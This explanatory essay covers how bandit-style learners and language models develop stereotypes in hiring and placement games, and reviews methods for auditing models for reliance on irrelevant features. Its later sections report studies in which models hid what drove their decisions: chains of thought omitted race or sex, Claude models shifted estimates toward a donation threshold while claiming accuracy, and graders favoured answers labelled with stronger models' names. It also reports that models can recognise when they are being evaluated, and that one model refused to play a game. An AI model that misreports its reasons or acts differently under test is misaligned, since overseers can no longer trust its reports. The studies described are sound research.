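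The distributions are beta distributions with two parameters. A success raises the first by one, and a failure raises the second by one. All groups start at beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. With four groups, each has a 25% chance of being the first choice. If the first choice succeeds, its distribution becomes beta(2, 1) and its chance of being picked next rises to 40%. After n successes in a row, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 4), or 67% after five and 79% after ten. If the first choice fails instead, its chance falls to 10%. Every group keeps some chance of being picked, but some are picked very rarely.

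Bai et al. ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds in which all four groups helped the learner 90% of the time. Using Thompson sampling, the learner mostly dealt with one group and rated it above the rest. When it picked groups at random, it dealt with all of them about equally and its estimates were more accurate. When the groups really differed, with success rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. The false differences therefore came from using a good method on groups that were equally helpful, and that helped so often that the learner had little reason to try the others.

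In another version, the learner started with a prior of beta(10, 1) for one group and settled on that group faster. Its starting estimate for the group, 10/11 or about 0.91, was almost exactly right. The prior was unfair because the learner started everyone else at 0.5.

People behave similarly. In two online experiments with 2,404 English-speaking adults, Bai et al. reproduced the false impressions with a game set in the fictional Toma City. Participants had points to invest in a small business and could ask members of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, for help. Some of the people they chose increased the points and shared them, and others did not. Each shared return was worth one cent. After 40 rounds, participants estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help and rated its warmth and competence.

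None of these explanations requires dislike of outsiders, limited attention or a shortage of members of some group, the causes that psychologists more often propose for stereotypes. Bai et al. argue that prejudice can arise without those causes, though they don't deny that the causes exist. They add that an adaptive origin does not make a stereotype accurate or morally right.

### Language models as hiring consultants

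Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of this game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) had designed the game for human players, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. The player is a consultant who recommends people for jobs in Toma City. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one new applicant from each of the four groups, and the player knows only which group each applicant belongs to. The player picks an applicant, learns at once whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

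The 20 jobs fall into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are seen as high in both, lawyers as high in competence only, childcare aides as high in warmth only, and janitors as low in both. A player may therefore develop a separate preference for each kind of job, such as Tufas for medicine and Wekis for cleaning.

To measure this sorting, Wu and colleagues define a stratification index:

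SI = E_r[ H(U) − E_g[ H(p_g,r) ] ]

Here p_g,r is the distribution of group g's hires over the four job classes in game r, and U is an even distribution over those classes. H is entropy, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, which measures how spread out a distribution is. E_g and E_r are averages over groups and games. U has an entropy of 2 bits and a group confined to one class has 0, so the index runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (every group in a single class).

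The next table shows the index for a game in which all four groups have ten hires each, spread in the same proportions.

| Hires from each group, from its most to its least common job class | Index |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |

Random choice scores 0.25 instead of zero because ten hires rarely fall evenly into four classes. The 200 people in the comparison group scored 0.84, equivalent to seven hires out of ten in a group's most common class. The most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39. Qwen 2.5-72B came closest to the human score, with 0.89 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83. Each of these figures covers 30 games.

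The models learned in context, from the record of past hires and points in the growing conversation. Tang and colleagues had planted the misleading pattern in their prompts, but here the examples arose by chance from each model's own choices.

The index measures whether groups end up in different jobs, so a low score doesn't guarantee that every group gets work. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the job classes are equally common, the index equals the mutual information between group and job class, or how much knowing a hire's group reveals about the kind of job. If a model hired a Tufa for all 40 vacancies, knowing a hire's group would reveal nothing about the job, and the model would score 0 even though it hired no one from the other three groups.

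In every family that Wu and colleagues tested, the newer or larger models sorted applicants more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly, which puts Haiku at or below the level of random choice. A model could score that low by choosing fairly, by ignoring the feedback or by favouring one group throughout, and the index doesn't distinguish between these. The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. If so, weaker models sorted applicants less partly because they failed to learn anything from the game, including a prejudice.

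The trend still undermines a common way of checking models. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard set of questions about known social stereotypes, tended to sort more in the hiring game. BBQ asks isolated questions about existing groups, so a model has no chance to form a view from experience.

### Whether the prejudices are really new

A model might have assigned jobs to the invented groups based on the sound of their names or their order in the prompt. To test for this, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's distribution of jobs changed from one game to the next, on a scale where 0 means a group got the same jobs every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The Tufas might become doctors in one game and janitors in the next, as one would expect if early luck determined which jobs each group got.

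When the groups had real labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and the jobs were ones that people stereotypically associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted about as strongly as before (1.21 to 1.52), but the variation between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly reproducing associations they already had.

By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's result for invented groups when it answered directly looks less new than the others. It varied by only 0.30 between games, compared with 0.61 when the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.45 to 0.60 for the other models. The researchers also asked the models to fill 400 single vacancies without feedback and computed the index over all of them. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, with Claude Sonnet 4 the highest. Chance evens out over that many hires, so random choice would score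 about 0.02, and some of the models thus seem to have leaned towards certain groups or pairings from the start. The researchers took the scores as strong evidence against initial associations because they compared them with 0.25, the score for random choice in games of only 40 hires. Claude's 1.79 probably combines an initial leaning with what it learned in the game. For most of the others, the large variation between games is good evidence that the sorting arose from experience.

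### Attempts to reduce the sorting

Making a model's choices more random did little to help in tests by Wu and colleagues, though it should help if the trouble is too little exploration. They raised the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, to 1.5 for four models. Three showed no significant change, and Qwen 2.5-72B fell only to 0.91, still above the human level. One likely reason is that a model that is nearly certain of its answer will still give it at a higher temperature. Temperature also adds randomness to every word a model writes, and the models that had to write out their reasoning produced gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

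Asking the models to write out their reasoning at the normal temperature lowered the index for most of them, but often not significantly, and every model stayed well above random choice. In an agent framework where the models alternated between reasoning and actions, GPT-4o still scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42.

Changing the game's success rate had larger effects. When applicants succeeded only 10% of the time, a model had less reason to stay with any group. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with written reasoning but remained at 1.23 without it. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning fell below the random level. Because a 10% success rate for every job is unrealistic, the researchers also asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 without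 reasoning and 0.60 with it.

The sorting also occurred without the hiring story or points. In one variant, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities, and in another they assigned conscripts to army camps. The only goal in both was to make as many successful placements as possible. The index averaged 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts.

Wu and colleagues used the refugee version to test whether the models would rely less on ethnic group if given more information about each person. The table gives the average fall in the index with the added information.

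| Information added about each refugee | Average fall in index |
|---|---|
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |
| Age | 0.43 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |

The researchers conclude that features people consider important in resettlement work better than trivial ones. The results for education and the two combinations support this, but tattoo shape helped as much as age did. The hair colours were red, green, blue and purple, and the tattoos were triangles, squares and circles, so neither feature was obviously related to whether someone would settle in Halifax.

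These falls could also mean that the models replaced one prejudice with another. The index counts only sorting by ethnic group. A model that stopped sending Kets to the north and started sending people without a high-school diploma there would have a lower index but would still be prejudiced, because the researchers assigned age and education at random. More information about a person usually improves accuracy, but in this game it also gave the models more features from which to draw false conclusions.

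Appeals to fairness sometimes reduced the sorting, but not nearly as much as a bonus for variety did. Wu and colleagues tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, telling the model that it valued equality and fairness, and describing Toma City as a place that valued diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after being told that it valued equality and fairness.

The bonus for each hire was

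1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa among the doctors and teachers earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this rule, almost all the models sorted less than random choice would, and less than people playing with the same bonus. Gemini was the exception.

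They could score below random choice because the bonus rewards keeping the numbers even, and random choice doesn't keep them even. The bonus is also very large. With ten vacancies in each class, hiring one group per class would earn about 11.7 bonus points over the game, while spreading hires as evenly as possible would earn about 26.7. That difference of 15 points is more than a player could gain from anything else in the game. The result shows that the models could vary their choices when the score rewarded it, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a smaller incentive, or with an employer who wanted fairness but could not express it as a formula.

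### What repetition costs, and to whom

One can object that the models did nothing wrong. Their instructions were to make as many good hires as possible. With a success rate of 90% for everybody, any sequence of choices yields 36 good hires out of 40 on average, and exploring would not have increased that number. The objection also applies to the version with a 10% success rate, where any sequence yields four on average.

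The objection is sound for the employer. But the choices also decide which applicants become doctors and which become janitors, and the employer's score doesn't reflect that. The false beliefs can also outlast the game. After playing, people rated some groups as more competent or caring than others, and they might act on those ratings in a situation where doing so does lead to worse results.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which exploration could improve results. Each group had a 90% success rate in its best class of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each class. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and the worst group 23.3% of the time.

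The task was very hard because 40 rounds spread evenly over four groups and four classes provide only two or three observations of each combination. A perfect record-keeper who tried every combination equally often and named the group with the most successes would be right only about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, the record-keeper would reach 39%, whereas the models, which were told they had 80 rounds, stayed at 26.2%. Their failure to improve with more rounds is better evidence of poor exploration than their score after 40 rounds.

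Forcing variety leads to fewer good hires when the groups really do suit different jobs. A consultant who knew the best group for every class would expect 36 good hires, while one who spread hires evenly would expect 33. In a test where each group truly suited one kind of job, Wu and colleagues found that the bonus could lower the success rate because it penalised correct choices. They see this as the method's main limit, since whoever sets the bonus has to know beforehand whether the groups differ, and usually nobody does.

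But a consultant who settled on a group for each class by luck would also expect 33, so variety does no worse than a prejudice of that kind. It does worse only than choosing from knowledge, which a learner can't acquire without some variety first.

The same remedy can be used on a smaller scale in the workshop. Suppose the robot believes that 45% of hooded borrowers return tools late and refuses them all, but its owner has it make ten trial loans to hooded people chosen at random. If the belief is correct, the owner should expect four or five late returns and has only a 2% chance of seeing fewer than two. If hooded borrowers are now late only 10% of the time, that chance is 74%. Ten loans would therefore usually reveal that the rule is outdated, at the risk of a few late returns. An owner who looks only at this month's returns has no reason to take that risk, and the people the robot refuses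 would gain most from it.

### Learners that copy one another

Prejudice can also spread when machines imitate one another rather than rely on their own experience. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), Whitaker, Colombo and Rand simulated simple agents that could donate to members of their own group or to outsiders. Each agent's strategy included a level of prejudice against outsiders, and agents tended to copy the strategies of others who were doing better. Prejudice spread through the population even though the agents could do little more than compare results and imitate. It was harder for prejudice to take hold when there were more subpopulations.

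These agents had a setting for prejudice from the start, so the simulation explains how prejudice spreads once it is available as a strategy, but not how a learner comes to treat a hood as a warning. Together with the bandit models, though, it suggests that prejudice depends partly on how machines share what they learn. If ten workshops pool their loan records, one late return at first contact is one record among many, but if nine of them copy the tenth's rule, that return can lead all ten to refuse loans to a group.

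### From the game to real decisions

The simulations show that a prejudice can form without dislike or biased data. The hiring game leaves out much of what real decisions involve, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in banks or personnel departments.

A real recruiter, human or machine, has a CV and not just the name of a group. In the refugee experiment, adding details brought most models' choices close to random, although Claude and Gemini stayed around 0.7. Feedback is also slower and less reliable outside the game. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new doctor is good, and may rely on a supervisor who, like the workshop's clerk, marks some people down unfairly. Slow feedback gives a model fewer chances to draw hasty conclusions or to correct them.

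In the hiring game there was always an applicant from every group, so avoiding one group never left a job unfilled. But a bank that turns down a good borrower may have nobody else to lend to, and so lose the interest. This gives it a reason to reconsider people it has been refusing, if it suspects that some of them would repay.

Another limitation is that developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which were among the strongest models in the study. The rise from older to newer models within each family is a reason to repeat the test on current systems, but it does not show how those systems behave.

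Whether the same group is always disadvantaged also depends on how long a system remembers. In the game, each conversation started with no memory of earlier ones, and the favoured group usually changed from one conversation to the next. An employer who used a separate conversation for each of a thousand vacancies might treat many individual applicants unfairly without consistently disadvantaging any one group. If a single assistant with a lasting memory handled all thousand vacancies, its first few hires could influence every later decision, and the same group would lose out each time.

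## How to find out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature

The example states the robot's rule, so we know that it distrusts hoods. Owners of real systems have less information. Some have only a log of past decisions, some can also submit invented cases, and a few can read and change the numbers inside the model. Tests that need more access can establish more, but all of them can give misleading results.

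### Comparing error rates between groups

A subgroup audit calculates a separate error rate for each group, which requires the model's decisions, what happened afterwards and each person's group. In the first workshop, where the records don't include shifts, the robot refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The table counts a decision as correct if the robot lends to someone who would be punctual or refuses someone who would be late.

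| Borrowers | Number | Decision | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, day work | 10 | Refuse | 1 | 10% |
| Hood, night work | 10 | Refuse | 8 | 80% |
| No hood, night work | 10 | Lend | 2 | 20% |
| No hood, day work | 70 | Lend | 63 | 90% |
| **All** | **100** | | **74** | **74%** |

Hooded day workers are only a tenth of the borrowers, so the robot's failure with them barely lowers its average accuracy. The choice of groups also matters. An audit that separated borrowers only by whether they wore hoods would find accuracies of 45% for those with hoods and 81% for those without, and would miss the 10% accuracy for hooded day workers.

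An overall score can also hide opposite faults, because they cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found this in reward models, which rate other models' answers. Leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones.

An audit can miss a shortcut if the test data share the training data's misleading pattern. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. On new pictures with the same pattern, these networks scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained without the misleading link scored 0.89 to 0.90 on new pictures like those they were trained on, so the shortcut looked like an improvement. When the watermark was equally common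 on cats and dogs, the networks that had learned the shortcut scored only 0.79.

Conversely, an error gap doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Suppose the robot has correct shift records, never sees hoods and refuses all night workers. It refuses two of the 11 punctual borrowers with hoods (18%) and two of the 65 without (3%). The gap is unfair to the hooded borrowers, but it arises because a larger share of them work nights.

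The log may also be missing outcomes. If a robot refuses to lend to anyone in a hood, its log has no record of whether people in hoods return what they borrow, so the owner can't audit how it treats them without making some trial loans.

### Describing people at random

An owner who can submit cases doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The owner invents borrowers, decides each of their features by a coin toss, and records the model's predictions. A regression then estimates how much each feature contributes:

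prediction = a + b·h + c·s

As before, h is 1 for a hood and s is 1 for night work. The coin tosses break the link between hoods and night work, so b measures only the hood's effect on the prediction. The robot that uses correct shift records and ignores hoods predicts an average risk of 45% for real borrowers with hoods and 18.75% for those without. Among the invented borrowers, half of each group works nights, so the average prediction is 45% for both groups and b is zero.

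The robot with noisy shift records gives a different result. It predicts a risk of 24% for recorded day workers with a hood and 12.4% for those without. For recorded night workers, the predictions are 66% and 35.5%. The regression gives b = 0.21 and c = 0.33, so the hood influences the robot about two thirds as much as the recorded shift does. But b doesn't show that a hood adds 12 percentage points for day workers and 31 for night workers. Adding a term d·h·s to the regression would capture that difference.

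An owner who records only the robot's decisions, and not its predictions, can miss its reliance on the hood. With a cutoff of 30%, this robot refuses everyone recorded as a night worker and lends to everyone else. The hood never changes a decision, so a regression on the decisions would give it a weight of zero. If tools run short and the owner lowers the cutoff to 20%, the robot starts refusing day workers in hoods.

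A similar effect may explain a result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). In one of the hiring tests, racial bias disappeared when commercial language models had to write out their reasoning, then returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks don't explain the change, but a stricter cutoff can reveal a difference that a lenient one hides.

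For decades, researchers have applied the same logic to human employers in correspondence experiments, in which they send out invented job applications. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares language models' decisions with the results of such experiments.

The method needs many cases. If half of n invented borrowers wear hoods, the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups has a standard error of up to 1/√n. With 400 borrowers that is five percentage points, which is too large to detect a four-point effect reliably. With 2,500 it is two points. Choosing features by coin toss also produces unrealistic borrowers, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience, and how a model treats them may be weak evidence of how it treats real people.

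### Changing one feature of the same person

A counterfactual test compares each case with an edited copy of itself. If φ(x) is the model's judgement of person x, and x′ is the same person with one feature changed, the shift is

Δ = φ(x′) − φ(x)

Adding a hood to a bare-headed borrower raises the first robot's predicted risk by about 26 points (45 − 18.75), whoever the borrower is. For the robot with noisy records, the increase is 12 points for a recorded day worker and 31 for a recorded night worker. For a robot that uses only work shifts, it is zero. The test changes only the hood, so differences between people don't add noise, and it usually needs fewer cases than a test with random descriptions.

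Language models are harder to test because their answers can change with the order of the options or from one run to the next. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two descriptions of a pictured person, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". It asked each question in four orderings, three times each. Here φ is the share of valid answers that gave the favourable word. If a model gave that word in 7 of 12 answers for the original face and 10 of 12 for the edited one, Δ would be 0.25.

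A single face could have a peculiarity that interacts with the edit, so Kolli and colleagues generated 500 base faces and made about 50 versions of each. People reviewed 90% of the images to check that the edits had changed only what they were supposed to. Of the images they reviewed, 98% passed, and the researchers regenerated the ones that failed.

The clothing edits changed two things at once, because the original faces were head-and-shoulders portraits and the edited versions had to show the whole body. The change in judgement for a business suit therefore includes any effect of seeing the person's body. Comparing two full-length pictures in different clothes would avoid this problem. Averaging over faces can also hide an effect. Multiple piercings made judgements slightly more favourable for women and less favourable for men, so their average effect was close to zero.

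In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people at work. They used an image model to edit each face into ten combinations of race and sex, leaving the clothes and background unchanged. When a test showed two versions side by side, they asked the question twice, swapping the positions, and kept the answer only if the model being tested chose the same person both times. They dropped 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

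Edited photographs keep the details of real scenes, but an edited face may not match the body, as when a woman's face is put on a man's body. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mismatch affected guesses about salary. The gap in favour of men was 11.2% when the edited face matched the sex of the original person and 14.8% when it didn't, so the mismatch may have enlarged the gap but didn't create it. Editing can also change the facial expression unintentionally. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Removing those images barely changed the pattern of results for perceived safety.

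Fully generated faces allow far more test cases and closer control of pose and lighting. But the generator learned from pictures of people and may have stereotypes. If it gives poor people tired eyes, a test of how the model being tested responds to poverty will also measure how it responds to tired eyes. The model might also react differently to generated portraits than to ordinary snapshots.

Both approaches improve on comparing photographs of different people. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on their edited photographs and on an older set of uncontrolled ones. Its salary guesses differed more between groups on the older set, for every group they measured. The results for education guesses were mixed. The two sets contain different people and scenes, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from clothes and backgrounds.

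The wording of the question needs as much scrutiny as the pictures. For the side-by-side comparisons, Chen and colleagues instructed the models to approximate how people in society might judge someone, even if the judgement reflected a stereotype. The answers may therefore reflect what a model has learned about human prejudice, not how it would treat an applicant. Their salary tasks contain no such instruction, so they are better evidence of the model's own tendency. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that asking a model to choose between people gives systematically different results from asking about one person at a time, so the test should use the same form as the real system.

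When a model judges text, a test that swaps only names can underestimate its reliance on irrelevant features. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested a system that judges call-centre workers. Changing a name to suggest another ethnicity reversed 6.0% of its judgements, while cultural cues in the language reversed 9.7%. Some judgements also change when the same question is asked twice, and reversal rates include these changes, so testers need to measure how often they happen.

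If the output is free text, the evaluator also has to decide when two answers count as different. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini failed 75% of cases under one measure of similarity and at most 6% under another.

A counterfactual test covers only the feature it changes. If a model treats a postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, editing the applicant's stated ethnicity may not affect the model's output. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and varied only the college affiliation, between historically Black universities and mostly White ones nearby. Some models still favoured the candidates whose college suggested that they were Black.

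### Marking the parts that mattered

Testers with access to a network's calculations can use attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it affected the output. Some methods estimate how much the output would change if each pixel of a photograph changed slightly. The scores form a map of the photograph, and a bright patch over a borrower's hood would seem to show that the hood affected the output.

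Clark and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt such maps. They applied five popular methods to their cat and dog networks, using pictures with and without the watermark. Every method marked the watermark as important, whether the network had learned it as a clue, had seen it equally often on cats and dogs, or had never seen it in training. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in its importance score, but its having been a clue explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter that does not use the network. A hood also has a strong outline, so a map could highlight it even if the robot ignored it.

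In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attribution maps could confirm that a network used a visible signal if the tester already knew what to look for. They were less useful for the blur, and they sometimes wrongly indicated that a network used a signal when it didn't. In a study with 200 people, participants who weren't warned about possible spurious signals couldn't detect them with any of the three kinds of explanation tested.

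More recent methods have done better, but on narrower tasks. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures only whether a model relied on the image, the text or both. Adding a misleading mark to pictures of digits raised the image's share of importance from 39.6% to 74.9%, and the method separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the evaluation used at most 15 inputs per group. The method also looks for departures from a model's usual behaviour, so it would find nothing unusual in a model that always relied on hoods.

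*Hide and Seek* (2026) scores named concepts instead of pixels. As networks came to depend more on a planted shortcut, the scores for the real concepts fell. Those scores correlated with the network's accuracy on clean pictures at 0.82 and 0.85. Three versions of a rival method failed to track the change consistently. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing what to test next. If a map highlights the hood, the owner can edit the hood out and see whether the prediction changes.

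### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's internal activity. If a probe can distinguish hooded borrowers from bare-headed ones, the network has encoded the difference somewhere, but the difference may not affect its risk estimate.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise. They recorded the activity of three small open models on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and on others typical of beginners. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' average gave a direction e in the space of internal activity. The expertise score for a new text with activity h is how far it lies along that direction:

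E = h · e / ‖e‖

The researchers then added information about the user to questions about 20 occupations. A relevant job raised the score, as it should, but income, race and sex also changed it. Income affected the models' answers too, whereas their reading level hardly changed with race or sex. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss a bias that the model still represents. The evidence is weaker for race and sex than for income, and one of the paper's captions reports no significant differences by race or sex.

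To show that the direction affects decisions, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it, a technique called steering. In a hiring task, pushing Llama-3-8B towards "beginner" cut the share of candidates it accepted from 95.3% to 41.2%. But in that model, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction can't have been a simple measure of merit. Steering shows only that a large artificial push changes decisions. The much smaller differences between groups may not change them, and the researchers found no significant differences in hiring rates between the groups.

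Removing the feature, which researchers call ablation, is a more direct test. Karvonen and Marks took the direction u that separates a model's average activity for two groups, scaled to length 1, and moved every case to the midpoint b between them:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose hooded borrowers average 3 along this direction and bare-headed ones average 1. The operation sets everyone's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. If the difference in predicted risk between the two groups disappears, information along that direction was producing the gap.

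Karvonen and Marks removed the race direction mainly to correct bias, but doing so also helped them interpret the college experiment. A college might affect a decision through its prestige instead of its link to race. Removing the race direction, which they had derived from separate, invented cases, greatly reduced the college's effect. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

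The tester has to find the direction from suitable comparisons. In the workshop, half of the hooded borrowers work nights, compared with an eighth of the others. If the network's activity changes by a for a hood and by c for night work, the average difference between the groups is a + 0.375c. Removing that direction would also remove some information about shifts, so the owner might attribute an effect of the shifts to the hood. Comparing hooded and bare-headed people on the same shift would isolate a. Removal can also damage a model in general, so a tester should check what happens after removing an unrelated direction. One of the models that Karvonen and Marks treated lost 3.7 points on a test of knowledge. If the gap remains after the feature's direction is removed, the network may still represent the feature in another form.

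### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these tests begin with a suspicion, and nobody may think to suspect hoods. Pan, Raj and Zhu built a framework to find associations without a list, which Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, tested on three language models. A model writes short stories about characters of different sexes, races or religions in 87 places, such as a school. A second model extracts each character's main traits and splits compound descriptions into simple ones. The framework then turns each trait into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges traits whose numbers are similar enough. For a trait Y and a group A, the framework computes

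S(Y, A) = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

Here n_A is the number of group A's characters with the trait, n_min is the lowest such number in any other group, and N_A is the number of characters in group A. The framework keeps a trait if S is above zero and the trait's frequency differs between groups by more than chance would easily explain (chi-squared test, p < 0.05). Finally, it discards traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female".

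Pan and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the extraction caught 98.6% of the relevant traits, and that 93.3% of the extracted traits were correct. These checks show that the steps work as intended, but the score counts traits as distinctive too easily because it compares each group only with the group where the trait is least common. If "nervous" described 30, 29, 28 and 10 characters out of 100 in four groups, it would count as distinctive of the first three. In the published results, for example, "nostalgic" is linked to both White and Asian characters in the same kind of setting. The results also depend on the prompt, and asking for unhappy stories raised the number of associations for women from 277 to 524. A story about a nervous borrower doesn't show that the model would refuse to lend to one, so each association is only a candidate for a counterfactual test.

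Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that second step too, for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might matter, without seeing any decisions. The system then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and counts how often the tested model accepts only one of them. Some models, for example, favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

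Testing more features produces more false alarms, so the system requires stronger evidence for each feature as the list grows. Suppose the workshop's owner tries 200 pairs, and the robot lends only to the bare-headed version in 14 and only to the hooded version in two. If hoods made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is convincing if the hood was one of ten features tested, because the threshold is then 5% divided by ten, or 0.5%. With 100 features the threshold drops to 0.05%, and the result no longer meets it.

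Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in a model to test the system, which detected 85% of the secret ones. But the researchers had thought of those biases, and the system can't find a feature that the proposing model never suggests or that doesn't appear in the applications. For pictures, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead groups attribution maps by recurring patterns. This method needs no list of candidate features, though it depends on the maps being right.

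### Reasons that leave out the deciding feature

Asking the model why it refused someone seems like the easiest test. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an owner could search it for mentions of hoods.

Evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it uses an irrelevant feature. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where their decisions were biased and found no mention of race or sex. They then checked 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and again found no mention of either.

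Arcuschin and colleagues report a similar case from lending. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical figures, it called the applicant's debts too high in one and acceptable in the other.

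An explanation that doesn't mention the feature can still be true, because some decisions change by chance. Suppose the decision changed in 250 of 2,500 pairs, 171 in one direction and 79 in the other. The excess of 92 is evidence that the feature influenced decisions, but chance could account for the other 158. The test shows that the feature affected the approval rate, but not which applications were decided by it.

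Mentioning a feature also doesn't prove that the model used it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as citing the feature, so their search for unspoken biases would miss a biased model that called the feature irrelevant.

Models sometimes deny relying on an irrelevant feature that affects their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical estimates after telling them that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached that side, while repeatedly saying that they were being accurate. Qwen models were more open about aiming for the donation.

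Another of their experiments is closer to judging whom to trust. Coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of several models. Every agent gave higher grades to answers labeled with a more capable model's name, and their reports mostly showed no sign that the names had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The agents could read the answers, so they had less reason to rely on names than someone judging unseen work would.

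### Models that recognise a test

A model might also pass because it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could use the internal activity of all six models studied to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing.

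It is hard to measure how well a model recognises tests. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their measurements came from which model had written the ordinary conversations used for comparison. Changing that model could even change how models ranked at spotting tests. A probe or a model may therefore seem to recognise tests when it has only learned to recognise a writing style, which is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the hospital token in the X-rays.

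Even if a model recognizes a test, that doesn't prove it behaves differently. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in simple hiring tests but gaps of up to 12 percentage points when they added details such as a real company's name and culture. The models may have recognized the simple tests as tests, but the details could also have changed their decisions in other ways, and the study didn't try to separate these explanations. Context can matter for reasons that have little to do with being tested. All the models in *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt was set in 1990 than when it was set in 2030.

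A tester can at least avoid obvious clues that the model is being tested. Two CVs that differ only in a name look like an experiment if the model sees them together, so the tester can put each in a separate conversation, among ordinary applications and with the instructions that the real system uses. Removing an internal feature is of limited help, because a model that suppresses its bias during the test already treats the two CVs alike, so the removal has no difference to reduce.

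More simply, the workshop's owner can recruit volunteers whom the robot has never met, toss a coin to decide which of them wear hoods, and send them to the counter on ordinary working days to borrow a tool. The robot could not tell them from its other customers, so the owner would learn how it treats people in hoods in practice.

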